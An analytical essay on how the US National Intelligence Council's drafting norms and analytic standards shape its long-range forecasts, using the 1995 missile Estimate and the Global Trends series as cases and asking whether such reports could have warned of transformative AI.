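# How intelligence agencies' norms shape their long-range foresight about technology

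## The US National Intelligence Council and the rules its analysts write under

The National Intelligence Council (NIC) is a group of senior US government analysts who write assessments for the whole intelligence community, the 18 agencies and offices that collect and analyse intelligence under the oversight of the Director of National Intelligence. Most of what they write is secret, but from 1997 to 2021 the NIC also published a public report, *Global Trends*, about every four years. Each edition covered the next 15 to 20 years. Could such a report have warned of transformative AI? What about the way intelligence analysts write these reports made that harder?

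Transformative AI is AI able to change the economy and the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. The definition depends on the size of the effect, so a chatbot does not qualify just because it is popular, and a system does not need to think like a person.

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2015* (2000) said that most experts saw the revolution in information technology as the most significant global transformation since the Industrial Revolution. It also conceded that few people had predicted the impact of information technology fifteen years earlier. A public intelligence report could therefore make a very large claim about technology, at least when the change was well under way and most experts already agreed on it, which is easier than making the claim in advance.

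### What the council writes, and for whom

The NIC dates from 1979 and sits in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Its core staff are the National Intelligence Officers, each an expert on a region or a subject. According to ODNI's *Who We Are*, they coordinate the assessments of all the intelligence agencies and represent those agencies at policy meetings convened by the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy. They also serve military decision-makers and Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)*.

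The council's legal basis is the U.S. Code's *National Intelligence Council* section, which Congress enacted in 2004. Under it, the Director of National Intelligence appoints the members, from inside or outside government, and can dismiss them at will. The director must also make sure that the council satisfies policymakers' needs. Both provisions could discourage the council from delivering unwelcome news about the distant future, because its members depend on one political appointee for their jobs and its readers are mostly dealing with this year's problems.

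The same law requires the heads of the agencies to support the council "as appropriate", which leaves them some discretion. Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (November 2026) reported that the CIA was reluctant to lend staff to the NIC and that Jay Clayton, the current director, was struggling to find analysts. The council still operates, although its Strategic Futures Group, which produced *Global Trends*, closed in 2025.

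The council's most authoritative product is the National Intelligence Estimate. The agencies review a draft and either agree on its wording or register a dissent, a process officials call coordination. By law, the finished Estimate must include the alternative views of agencies that disagree. The 2008 directive on the council, which the Federation of American Scientists' *A New DNI Directive on the National Intelligence Council* summarises, makes the Estimate the intelligence community's authoritative written judgment. Several of the Estimates that ODNI has made public in some form look less than a decade ahead. A 2023 Estimate on how North Korea might exploit its nuclear weapons and a 2024 one on "gray zone" conflict, meaning hostile acts short of open war, both stop at 2030.

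The annual threat assessment is an unclassified summary of current threats to the United States, which the director releases at public hearings of the Senate and House intelligence committees. It covers terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, economic troubles, crime, and cyber and technological threats.

*Global Trends* takes the longest view of the three and has the least official standing. The 2021 edition states that it is not the coordinated view of the intelligence community. It also drew far more on outsiders than an Estimate usually would, and its foreword thanks academics, business leaders in Asia, civil society groups in Africa and high school students in Washington. The report is intended mainly for officials early in a new administration. John Gannon, who chaired the National Intelligence Council in 2000, hoped it would get them to think "beyond their inboxes".

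| Edition | Published | Years from publication to the year in the title |
|---|---|---|
| *Global Trends 2010* | February 1997 (limited), November 1997 (public) | 13 |
| *Global Trends 2015: A Dialogue About the Future With Nongovernment Experts* | December 2000 | 15 |
| *Global Trends 2020: Mapping the Global Future* | December 2004 | 16 |
| *Global Trends 2025: A Transformed World* | November 2008 | 17 |
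| *Global Trends 2030: Alternative Worlds* | December 2012 | 18 |
| *Global Trends 2035: Paradox of Progress* | January 2017 | 18 |
| *Global Trends 2040: A More Contested World* | March 2021 | 19 |

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* page describes the report as a look at the next 15 years. *National Intelligence Council Releases New Edition of “Global Trends” Report* (Price, 2017), which passed the Council's announcement on to librarians, gives the 2017 edition a horizon of 20 years. Both figures are rounded. From 2000 onwards, every edition appeared between a presidential election and the following March.

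### Forecast, scenario and warning

In April 2021 a reviewer for Diplomatic Courier wrote that earlier editions had forecast a global pandemic, though the NIC admitted to underestimating how disruptive one would be. People often confuse three different activities, and how much credit the NIC deserves depends on which one it was doing when it wrote about pandemics.

A forecast gives the chance that a defined event will happen by a certain date. For instance, an analyst might write that AI has a 30 percent chance of doing most office work in the United States by 2040. In 2040, anyone can check whether this happened, and with enough such forecasts, people can tell good forecasters from bad ones.

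A scenario describes a possible future in enough detail for planners to reason about it. One might describe a 2040 in which the few states with most of the world's computing power dictate terms to the rest. The analysts who write it do not claim that this future is probable, so nobody can score them on whether it comes about. Scenarios are still useful, because a planner who works through several may find that a favourite plan succeeds in only one of them.

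In a warning, an analyst tells an official that a serious change may be coming, that there is reason to act now, and which signs would show the change approaching. For AI, one such sign might be programs doing a growing share of AI research. A warning can be justified even when the change is unlikely. An analyst who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten still has good reason to warn officials about it. The Federation of American Scientists' index of public directives, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes one from 2006 on a "National Foreign Intelligence Warning System". It is available only with redactions and is separate from the directives on the NIC and on analytic standards.

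*Global Trends* began as a forecast of sorts. The first edition, *Global Trends 2010* (1997), set out to present the "most likely consequences" of global trends. Alternative scenarios were discussed at the project's conferences, but the report deliberately avoided a long list of them. It also left out surprises, reasoning that sharp breaks with the past are rare, and concentrated on evolutionary change. This is a sensible way to be right most of the time, but it excludes, nearly by definition, anything on the scale of an industrial revolution that arrives quickly.

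Later editions gradually moved away from this, and their declared purpose came to be scenario work. The 2000 edition combined projections, made "with varying degrees of confidence", with four alternative futures in an appendix. By 2008 the council's chairman was telling readers, in the National Intelligence Council's *NIC 2025 project*, that the new report offered a range of possibilities, including potential discontinuities, and was not an exercise in prediction. The 2021 edition ends with five scenarios for 2040 that are not intended as predictions, but it still claims a reasonable degree of confidence for its projections about demographics, the environment, economics and technology.

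Warning is not among these stated aims. The closest is the hope, in the 2021 foreword, that readers would see what may lie beyond the horizon and prepare for a range of futures. If someone complains that the series missed transformative AI, the Council can fairly answer that it never promised a date or a warning. But it is hard to say which public document was supposed to give such a warning. The annual threat assessment deals with current threats, and Estimates such as those on North Korea and gray zone conflict cover only the next six or seven years.

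### Directive 203

Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets the rules for analytic writing across the community. According to researchers at the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes stated levels of confidence without explaining them. The Estimate turned out to be badly wrong. Partly in response, Congress in 2004 ordered an evaluation of the agencies' products that would check, among other things, whether analysts properly express uncertainty. The first version of the directive followed in June 2007. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed its replacement on 2 January 2015.

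ODNI has since made two technical amendments to the directive, neither of which changes the standards themselves. One concerns the ombuds, an official who hears analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure, and the other requires annual training. It is less certain whether anything changed later. ODNI's May 2025 copy shows no further revision. The Federation of American Scientists still listed the directive under its 2015 date in July 2026, but this is weak evidence because the listing also omits the two known amendments.

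There are five standards. Analysts must be objective, independent of political consideration and timely, must draw on all available sources, and must follow nine rules of craft. Those nine ask them to:

1. describe the quality of their sources;
2. express and explain uncertainty;
3. keep information apart from assumptions and judgments;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. address what matters to the reader, including implications;
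6. argue clearly;
7. explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones;
8. make accurate judgments;
9. use visual material where it helps.

For the second rule, the directive provides two fixed sets of phrases, in which each phrase stands for a range of probabilities. Analysts choose one set to use. Practitioners call this vocabulary estimative language.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
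| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst who mixes the two sets of probability terms must add a note that the terms express the same assessment of probability. The analyst must also state the likelihood of an event in a separate sentence from confidence, which concerns the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. An analyst can think an event very unlikely but have little confidence in that view, and this may be normal for questions about technology twenty years out.

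The NIC's assessments of "anomalous health incidents", the unexplained illnesses that US intelligence officers and others had reported, essentially found it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible. On the scale above, that means a chance of between one in twenty and one in five. Ingber reports in *Tulsi Gabbard rescinds the intelligence community's AHI assessments* that Gabbard, Clayton's predecessor, ordered the council to rescind two of these assessments for failing to meet analytic standards. A director can therefore use the standards to withdraw a judgment as well as to improve one.

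Everyday practice seems looser than the directive. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a Cipher Brief article by a former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments, says that only a tiny percentage of them used the directive's framework. Analysts wrote only "likely" or "unlikely". The article proposes a probability scale with four steps instead of seven, arguing that nobody can predict human behaviour to within five percentage points. Its account of everyday practice is one person's recollection, but it is a reason not to assume that every "likely" in an intelligence report means 55 to 80 percent.

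As written, Directive 203 supports long-range warning fairly well. Analysts should take particular care over alternatives when they forecast future trends and when they assess low-probability, high-impact events. Seen from 2008 or 2012, transformative AI plausibly fit both descriptions. Analysts should also name indicators that would change the likelihood of each alternative, and they should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. But the standards apply "in a manner appropriate to" each product's purpose, and likelihood is only one of several things analysts might address when they discuss alternatives, so a set of scenarios without probabilities does not plainly break the rules.

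### Four norms and what they rest on

Four norms bear on what a long-range report can say about technology. They differ a good deal in how binding they are.

**Consensus drafting.** Drafters look for wording that all the agencies can accept. The president then gets one text instead of 18, and no single agency can pass off its own view as everyone's. But each round of comments can make a precise judgment from a few specialists vaguer. A directive makes the NIC responsible for coordinated assessments, and the law requires Estimates to include dissent, but settling on wording that nobody objects to is a custom. It is unclear how far this custom shapes *Global Trends*, though the National Foreign Intelligence Board, on which the heads of the agencies sat, approved the 2000 edition for publication.

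**Reticence about US politics and policy.** Directive 203 forbids analysts to shape an assessment to advocate a policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX* shows that the 2007 version had much the same wording. Officials would soon stop trusting analysts who campaigned for policies. But the directive does not stop analysts from describing what the United States is doing or may do, and the 2000 edition named the role of the United States as one of its seven drivers, the forces that a report treats as causes of the future. Any wider reluctance to examine American politics or American companies is custom, and it could weaken foresight about a technology that American companies lead.

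*Global Trends* presents its scenarios without probabilities. This too is custom, since the directive provides words for stating a probability and encourages their use. There are respectable reasons for the omission. A percentage attached to a whole world in 2040 may be spuriously precise, and readers who learn which scenario is most likely may ignore the others. But without probabilities, an official cannot tell whether the analysts gave a scenario a 2 percent chance or a 40 percent chance, and those numbers would justify very different budgets.

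If NIC analysts have a **preference for geopolitical over technological drivers**, it is only a custom, since no law or directive ranks the drivers. The evidence for this norm is also more mixed than for the others. The 2000 edition listed science and technology among its seven drivers and said it gave them more weight than the 1997 edition had. The 2021 edition made technology one of four "structural forces". But the NIC introduced the 2012 edition as a stimulus to thinking about "rapid and vast geopolitical changes". The 2000 edition's assumption that no single driver or trend would dominate the world of 2015 may matter more than any of this. That assumption is a sound starting point for most periods, since technology usually takes effect through what states and economies do with it. Transformative AI would be the exception, because one technology would then outweigh most of the other drivers.

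## Consensus drafting: the 1995 missile estimate and its critics

Consensus drafting is strongest in National Intelligence Estimates, and the National Intelligence Council's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (NIE 95-19, 1995) shows its effects better than most. It is a forecast about a technology, and it looks about as far ahead as the early editions of *Global Trends*. Its 15 years ended in 2010, so the agencies' forecast can now be checked against what happened.

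### How the agencies coordinate an Estimate

An Estimate usually begins with a request from an official. Space Command and the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, which was developing weapons to shoot down missiles, requested this one.

1. The council settles the scope and the time span, and an analyst writes a draft.
2. Agencies with expertise in the subject review the draft and send comments.
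3. Their representatives meet and go through the text line by line.
4. Where they disagree, they look for wording that all of them can accept. An agency that cannot accept it registers a dissent.
5. The heads of the agencies meet to discuss and approve the result.

John McLaughlin, then the council's vice chairman for Estimates, described the process in testimony in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Analysis of the Long Range Missile Threat to the United States* (1997). Eight agencies contributed to the missile Estimate. McLaughlin insisted that the council does not impose consensus, and that it prints major disagreements in the main text and lesser ones in footnotes. But the participants compromised even on the time span. They settled on 15 years because 20 seemed too speculative, and five or ten were too short to help the officials who buy weapons.

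GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), a review by Congress's audit office, describes an Estimate as formally the assessment of one person, the Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed both the CIA and the wider intelligence community. The heads of the other agencies concur except where noted in the text.

In practice the drafting was untidy. A panel under Robert Gates, a former Director of Central Intelligence, reconstructed it in the CIA's *Independent Panel Review of "Emerging Missile Threats to North America"* (1996). The project lost its original drafter, the first draft was poor, and after months of delay the council rushed the final version in the autumn of 1995. The vice chairman for Estimates, a post McLaughlin had held since July, warned the council in October that the analysis was too thin, and a group of senior reviewers gave the same warning in late November. The Estimate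 went out despite these warnings, and the panel later called the response to them superficial.

### How an average can hide a disagreement

Suppose one of four agencies puts the chance of an event at 60 percent and the other three put it at 5 percent each. The mean is (60 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 18.75 percent, which counts as "very unlikely" in the vocabulary of Directive 203. Four agencies at 20, 20, 20 and 15 percent would produce the same mean and the same phrase, although none of them considers the event likely. An official who reads "very unlikely" cannot tell these two situations apart unless the Estimate prints the 60 percent as a dissent.

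If a precaution costs a quarter of the damage it would prevent, it is worth taking when the chance of the event is above 25 percent. An official who sees only the mean will not take it, but also seeing the 60 percent figure will at least lead the official to ask the agency why.

The mean, 18.75 percent, is a reasonable estimate for an outsider who thinks each of the four agencies is equally likely to be right. The agencies can do better because they can show each other their evidence. The lone agency may have a source that the others have not seen, and once they have seen it the best estimate is close to 60 percent. Or it may have misread a satellite photograph, and the best estimate is close to 5 percent. In a good coordination meeting, the agencies find out which of these is true. If they split the difference instead, their estimate is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

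Participants in real meetings rarely do this arithmetic, because they mostly argue about words. GAO found that the 1995 Estimate attached numbers to almost none of its key judgments and relied on phrases such as "feasible, but unlikely". A lone agency can have even less influence over negotiated wording than over an average, because three agencies that agree with each other may settle on wording that fits a 5 percent probability.

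### A forecast with no room for doubt

The National Intelligence Council's main judgment in the 1995 Estimate was that, in the next 15 years, no country apart from the major declared nuclear powers would build or otherwise obtain a ballistic missile that could threaten the contiguous 48 states or Canada. This judgment excluded Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom.

GAO complained that the 1995 Estimate's wording implied 100 percent certainty, which the evidence in the Estimate did not support. Critics of coordinated prose usually make the opposite complaint, that it is vague. McLaughlin told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that critics often accuse Estimates of drifting towards the "least common denominator", but that nobody was making that accusation this time.

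The body of the document was more careful than the key judgments on its first page, which ruled out a new intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), meaning one with a range above 5,500 km. In the body, the analysts called the likelihood of a new ICBM "low". They also described how North Korea might have a missile with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 km as early as 2010, though this would require a more aggressive programme than they thought likely and faster progress than they thought possible.

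The dissents stayed in the body of the Estimate too. GAO counted 12, mostly on technical points, and found none in the key judgments, which are the part that busy officials read. One plausible explanation is that the drafters treated agreement among the agencies as certainty about the world, although an event that eight agencies agree is unlikely can still happen. But this is a guess, because the Director of Central Intelligence refused GAO access to the officials who had prepared the Estimate.

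GAO also found that the estimate presented several assumptions as findings, including that no country with ICBMs would sell one and that a new ICBM needs about five years of flight tests. Consensus drafting is poor at catching such problems because agencies reviewing a text line by line spend their time on the points where they differ, and may never discuss an assumption they all share.

Critics also objected that the main judgment covered only the 48 contiguous states, leaving out Alaska and Hawaii. The Estimate said elsewhere that a North Korean missile in development, the Taepo Dong 2, could reach parts of Alaska and the far western Hawaiian islands, and some analysts thought it could be operational within five years, by 2000. McLaughlin replied that the second key judgment covered Alaska and Hawaii clearly enough. The Gates panel disagreed and called the failure to consider the two states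 more fully "foolish from every possible perspective". It blamed a series of changes to the Estimate's title, which had narrowed the question while the work was under way.

### What the Gates panel concluded

The argument was heated because the United States was deciding whether to build a multibillion-dollar national missile defence. Some members of Congress alleged that analysts had played down the threat to please the White House. In its report to the CIA, the panel completely rejected this allegation. It found the Estimate "politically naive". Senior managers had stayed too far from the drafting and had not warned the analysts how others would use the result.

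The panel also thought the agencies had a better case than they presented. China took more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs, and India spent more than 15 on a satellite launcher, although both had far more resources than North Korea. No country had ever developed a multistage long-range missile without flight tests, which normally went on for years. The agencies had much of this kind of evidence in their background files.

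GAO and the panel can both be right. GAO found that the published text gave too little evidence for such certainty. The panel found the conclusion sound after seeing the files, which readers of the Estimate had no way of knowing about.

The panel's most useful criticism was that the Estimate never examined what would happen if an adversary did something the agencies did not expect. The panel recommended a "red team" of technically inventive people who would look for ways a missile threat could arrive before 2010. This directly addresses the weakness of averaging, because members of a red team can put an unusual view in writing without first winning over the other agencies.

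### The commission of 1998 and the rocket that followed it

Two years later, Congress got something like a larger red team. The Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, usually called the Rumsfeld Commission after its chairman, the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, had six months for its work and reported in July 1998. Garwin (1998), one of the nine members, recalls in *What we did* that the Republican leaders of Congress nominated six members and the Democratic leaders three.

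The commissioners unanimously concluded that North Korea and Iran could each inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. For several of those years, the United States might not know that the decision had been made, and in some plausible cases it might have little or no warning before a missile was ready for use. The analysts of 1995 had called foreign technical help a "wild card", but the commissioners called it "a fact".

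On 31 August 1998, less than seven weeks after the commission delivered its report, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, the Taepo Dong 1, to try to put a small satellite into orbit. The third stage failed. US intelligence agencies had expected a two-stage missile and did not know the third stage existed.

The launch made the commission look farsighted, and the commission did deserve credit in one respect, because the agencies had missed an important part of a rocket they were watching closely. But the launch was weak evidence that an ICBM was five years away. The rocket could have carried only a light payload as far as the United States, and North Korea had not shown that it could build a warhead that would survive re-entry.

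The 1995 Estimate gave two views of this rocket. Some analysts thought North Korea could test it at any time and deploy it within a year or two of a successful test. Others expected a first test around 1997 and suspected the missile might only be a way to try out technology. North Korea flew it once, in 1998, and never deployed it, so the second group was nearly right, and a text that blended the two views would have obscured its forecast.

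### "Could" and "likely"

The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), an unclassified summary of the next Estimate, treated what countries could do by 2015 and what they were likely to do as separate questions. Earlier arguments had run the two together. In *The Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (2000), Walpole, the intelligence officer in charge of the work, told senators that earlier Estimates had concentrated on the most likely outcomes, that the Rumsfeld Commission had looked only at what was possible, and that an honest analysis needed both.

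In its headline judgment, the National Intelligence Council ranked countries by how likely their ICBMs were to threaten the United States by 2015. Threats from Russia, China and North Korea were "most likely", Iran would "probably" pose one, and Iraq "possibly" would. Analysts disagreed about Iran. Some thought it would likely test an ICBM that could reach the United States before 2010, others put the chance of a test by then at no more than even, and a third group thought the chance was less than even by 2015. The agencies printed all of these views, along with an objection to their own method from some analysts, who felt that the prominence of "could" gave too much credence to developments that might prove implausible.

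That objection had force. "Could" is not in the table of probabilities, and Cirincione (2000), in *Assessing the Assessment*, observed that some readers take it to mean "remotely possible" and others "will". Cirincione also showed that changes in definition accounted for nearly all of the difference from the earlier Estimates. Besides shifting to "could", the agencies now counted threats to any of the 50 states and dated a threat from a missile's first flight test, about five years before its deployment. The new date was defensible, since a country that wants only to frighten its enemies may need no more than one successful test. Still, a reader who compared the headlines of 1995 and 1999 would have thought that missile programmes had advanced rapidly.

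### How the forecasts turned out

North Korea first flew the Taepo Dong 2 in July 2006, and it failed within a minute. In December 2012 the country put a satellite into orbit. It tested ICBMs twice in July 2017 and once that November, and by most outside calculations the last had the range to reach all the contiguous United States. Iran launched a satellite on a small rocket in 2009 but had not tested an ICBM by the end of 2017. Neither had Iraq, where the government fell to a US-led invasion in 2003.

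| Source and year | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council, 1995 | No new missile able to reach the contiguous states or Canada by 2010 | None by 2010; North Korea tested one in 2017 | Right |
| National Intelligence Council, 1995 | Taepo Dong 2 operational by 2000 (one view) or no earlier than 2005 (another view) | First flight in 2006, a failure | Later date right |
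| Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, 1998 | North Korea and Iran able to strike within about five years of a decision, Iraq within ten | North Korean tests in 2017; none by Iran or Iraq | Wrong if the decisions dated from 1998 or before; otherwise impossible to score |
| National Intelligence Council, 1999 | North Korean ICBM threat "most likely" by 2015 | Satellite in orbit in 2012; ICBM tests in 2017 | Right if a satellite launcher counts; otherwise two years early |
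| National Intelligence Council, 1999 | Iranian ICBM threat "probably" by 2015 | No ICBM test by 2017 | Wrong; the most sceptical analysts were right |
| National Intelligence Council, 1999 | Iraqi ICBM threat "possibly" by 2015 | No ICBM test | "Possibly" cannot be wrong; most analysts thought a test unlikely, and were right |

The 1995 consensus deserves credit for being right on its central question, with about seven years to spare, even though Congress attacked it for complacency. But one success does not show that its certainty was justified. If the true chance of a new ICBM had been 10 percent, a flat "no" would still have been right nine times out of ten. Diplomacy also helped the forecast come true. In September 1999 North Korea pledged to stop testing long-range missiles, and the 1995 analysts had said that they were not considering alternative political futures.

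The commission's forecast is harder to judge, because it counted years from a country's decision to acquire an ICBM, which nobody could observe. Thielmann (2003), in *Rumsfeld Reprise*, noted on the fifth anniversary of the report that none of the emerging missile states had flown a missile even half as far as an ICBM, and called it "spectacularly wrong about its principal premise". Thielmann was not a neutral judge, as he was a former official of the State Department's intelligence bureau, the only agency to dissent publicly from the alarmed view in 2001. But later events also counted against the forecast. If North Korea had already made its decision by 1998, it took at least 19 years to do what the commissioners thought would take about five.

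Wherever the 1995 and 1999 papers show analysts divided over timing, the less alarmed analysts came closer to the truth. The dissenting view worth keeping was often the sceptic's, although people who worry about losing outliers usually picture an ignored alarmist. Missile programmes tend to run late. If a technology ran early, the alarmed minority would be the one to listen to, and nobody in the coordination meeting can know in advance which kind of technology they are assessing.

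### What consensus is good for

The first argument for consensus is that it gives an estimate authority. An official who receives one text from eight agencies does not have to settle their disagreements, and no agency can take a more alarming version of its own to Congress. McLaughlin could say a year later that the agencies still unanimously supported the 1995 judgments. Their support did not end the dispute. Congress ordered an outside review, and by the time that review backed the agencies in December 1996, Congress had already passed legislation creating the commission too.

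The better argument for consensus drafting is that it catches errors. Analysts from eight agencies know things that a single drafter does not, such as how often rocket engines fail and how long other countries took to develop missiles. Unanimity alone is weak evidence, since the commissioners had access to the same data and were also unanimous, but were further from the truth. The two groups reached different conclusions mostly because they answered different questions. The commission asked how fast a determined country could move if things went well, which is a proper question for a red team, but readers did damage by treating the answer as a forecast.

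Reviewers catch errors best when they can check a forecast against a historical record. The Gates panel could point to decades of missile programmes in several countries. Advanced AI has no such history, so a reviewer who doubts an unusual forecast about it has little to go on except what colleagues think. Review is therefore likely to pull AI forecasts more strongly towards the average opinion.

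Despite these benefits, consensus drafting can make estimates bland and leave out outlying views, so much depends on whether dissents are published. In 1993 one department dissented from an Estimate's forecasts about ICBMs and satellite launchers. According to GAO, its view was very similar to the main judgment that all the agencies accepted in 1995. That judgment turned out to be right. In the 1999 Estimate, too, the split over Iran was more informative than the word "probably" in the headline.

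### Global Trends: review without a right to dissent

*Global Trends* does not go through this process. According to its 2021 foreword, it gives the National Intelligence Council's own perspective, not an "official, coordinated view". In principle, its writers can therefore include claims that eight agencies would never all endorse, and they have fewer people to satisfy. Mathew Burrows, an official on the council's staff, was the principal author of both the 2008 and 2012 editions.

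Authors still face some pressure to agree. The heads of the agencies approved publication of the 2000 edition. The council's regional and functional intelligence officers, who also oversee Estimates, reviewed and contributed to the 2012 draft. The 2021 authors asked for comments from inside and outside the government and revised the text in response. An author who has to work with these reviewers again soon has good reason to accept their changes, whatever the report's formal status.

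The 2021 foreword mentions another source of pressure, the challenge of organising so much analysis into a single coherent story and choosing which issues to leave out. If every officer wants space for a region or subject, the easiest solution is to give each of them a little. This would tend to produce a report in which many forces matter and none dominates, which is roughly what the 2000 edition assumed about the world of 2015. A specialist who thought one technology would outweigh everything else would be asking colleagues to give up space. No public record shows that this happened over AI, but the incentive is clear.

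Individual leaders also seem to have limited power over such habits. In 1996 GAO reported a former vice chairman of the council's view that good Estimates should use numbers, because people interpret the same words very differently. Gregory Treverton is the only person GAO's list of sources identifies as a former vice chairman. He was chairman of the council when it published the 2017 edition of *Global Trends*, and the scenarios in that edition carry no probabilities. He may have thought that scenarios are a different kind of work from Estimates.

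The most important difference from an Estimate is that an officer who disagrees with *Global Trends* has no equivalent to an agency's legal right to have its dissent printed in an Estimate. The officer can try to persuade the authors, or perhaps get the idea into one of the scenarios, where nobody has to say how likely it is. Otherwise the disagreement goes unrecorded. If one officer in four had put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 60 percent while the 2021 edition was in draft, readers of the published report could not have known.

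## How the reports treat the United States: the 2012 review and the new chapter

Before starting on the 2012 edition of *Global Trends*, the National Intelligence Council commissioned an academic study of the first four editions, to look for blind spots, biases and strengths. It then held a conference on how to correct the weaknesses. The National Intelligence Council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works*, a post on the project's blog, lists six things the reviewers wanted from the new edition:

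1. More on the role of the United States in the international system. Earlier editions had assumed that the country was central to it.
2. A clearer account of how much states matter compared with other actors, and of how the two govern together.
3. A better grasp of time and speed.
4. More discussion of crises and sharp breaks. Even the word "trends" in the titles suggested continuity.
5. More attention to ideology, including small shifts in outlook that change behaviour although nobody would call them an ideology.
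6. More work on second- and third-order consequences, perhaps through war games or simulations.

The reviewers thought the council had correctly predicted that China would rise and Russia would decline, but that China had kept rising faster than the council expected. They had a strong impression that the four reports, taken together, tended "toward underestimation of the rates of change".

Errors about growth rates compound over the length of a forecast. If analysts expect an economy to grow by 7 percent a year and it grows by 10 percent, after 15 years it will be 4.2 times its original size instead of the 2.8 times they expected, so their forecast will be about a third too low. If they expect a technology's performance to double every two years and it doubles every year, it will improve nearly 33,000-fold over the same period instead of 180-fold. A council that tends to underestimate growth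 rates will do much worse on a technology like this than on China.

The review's conclusion was an impression rather than a measurement, and outsiders could not check it. David Adesnik, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, noted in the Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030* that the full study was not available. He also doubted that the forecasts had all been right about direction. In 1997 the council expected North Korea to be transformed and military tension on the peninsula to end within 15 years, and it expected Russia's central government to keep losing authority. The first forecast was far too fast, and the second got the direction wrong. An analyst who sped up every forecast because of the review would have made some of them worse.

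The reviewers complained that readers could not tell what might change the United States' role. They thought US power might decline or the country might decisively reassert it, and they wanted the National Intelligence Council to consider how other powers would respond in each case. Mathew Burrows, the principal author, conceded the point when the council presented the new edition in December 2012. He said the original volumes had treated the United States as the one dominant power "forever, practically". This is also an error about speed, because analysts who never examine an assumption are in effect forecasting no change.

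The council had given the subject some attention. Its list of drivers in 2000 already included the role of the United States. *Global Trends 2025* (2008) hinted at changes in that role in each of its scenarios, and in one, "A World Without the West", the country withdraws from parts of the world and matters less. But the report also judged the United States better able than most countries to absorb shocks, "for various reasons".

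### The 2012 chapter

The council added a chapter on how the US role in the world might develop to fill the gap, partly because overseas readers had complained about it. Their complaint was reasonable, since American behaviour is one of the largest uncertainties a planner in Jakarta or Berlin faces.

In May 2012 the National Intelligence Council posted a summary of the draft chapter on its blog. The summary called the evolution of the United States over the next 15 to 20 years "a big uncertainty" and one of the most important variables for the international order. It described relative economic decline as inevitable and already under way. It said the most likely outcome was an economically restored United States, which would help the world cope with its problems during a long transition to several centres of power. It also said a "weak and defensive" United States would make a dysfunctional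 international system more likely.

The published version kept much of this, with small changes. It translated the draft's description of the country as "primus inter pares" into "first among equals". The draft also described the years since 1945 as an era of "unrivalled" American ascendancy. The report was right to drop the adjective, because the United States had a serious rival for most of that time.

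Adesnik still found the central claim confused. The council announced that the "unipolar moment" was over, yet it expected the United States to keep its lead in most kinds of power and face no coherent rival bloc. To Adesnik, this sounded like a description of the present. The report defined neither "unipolar" nor "hegemony", so readers had no baseline for measuring a decline, and newspapers drew opposite conclusions from the report. In one headline the country was "Out As Sole Superpower", and in another it remained a superpower.

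The chapter's domestic coverage is mainly about economic strength. It discusses growth, public debt and the boom in shale oil and gas, which the council expected to make the country energy independent within 10 to 20 years. Four years earlier, as Adesnik pointed out, the council had expected energy to be scarce, and it did not mention that its forecast had changed. The chapter contains little about parties, elections, regulation or public money for research.

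The chapter treats the United States as a cause of what happens elsewhere, but it mostly treats the country's own condition as a given. In its account, a stronger U.S. economy leads to a more orderly world. The economy's strength depends partly on decisions by Congress, presidents, regulators and companies, which the chapter covers much less. A writer in Time, whom the council had consulted for the two latest editions, complained that the 2012 scenarios lacked a consistent internal logic. Leaving out domestic politics would tend to have that effect, because a scenario in which the United States turns inward needs some account of whose decisions led to the change.

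The omission fits badly with something the council had learned about technology. Burrows told the launch audience that governance and regulation were often bigger obstacles to new technologies than the science. If so, American regulation should count among the drivers of any technology that Americans lead. Companies should count too. The Nation's *The US Intelligence Community's New Year Wish* objected that corporations seemed to have no role worth mentioning in the world of 2030. That criticism probably goes too far, since the council's team had held meetings in Silicon Valley, but it is fair when applied to a chapter about American power.

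In fairness, the reviewers had asked the council about the country's role in the international system and other powers' reactions to it, not for an account of American politics. The council was not timid in the chapter, either. In his State of the Union address in January 2012, President Obama had said that anyone who claimed America was in decline did not know what they were talking about. Later that year, his own intelligence council published its judgment that the American era was "fast winding down".

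### The 2017 edition and its critics

The next edition came out in January 2017, between Donald Trump's election and inauguration, and it was franker about conditions at home. The National Intelligence Council wrote that public trust in American leaders and institutions was falling, that politics was highly polarised and that rising spending on entitlements such as pensions was straining the budget. In an annex on North America, it added that domestic politics had put the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a large trade agreement, in doubt. Hostility to immigrants during the US election campaign had also caused resentment in Mexico, which might affect the country's 2018 presidential election.

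Still, the council wrote more directly about other countries' politics than about America's. It named Mexico's president and suggested that Mexican voters might turn to the left in 2018, as they did. It asked whether Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, would recover her political momentum. It did not name Trump, although he was about to take office. When the analysts came close to judging American politics, they attributed the judgment to others. "Outside observers" wondered whether Washington had the will and the means to keep leading, and "contemporary observers" saw signs of renewal in some communities.

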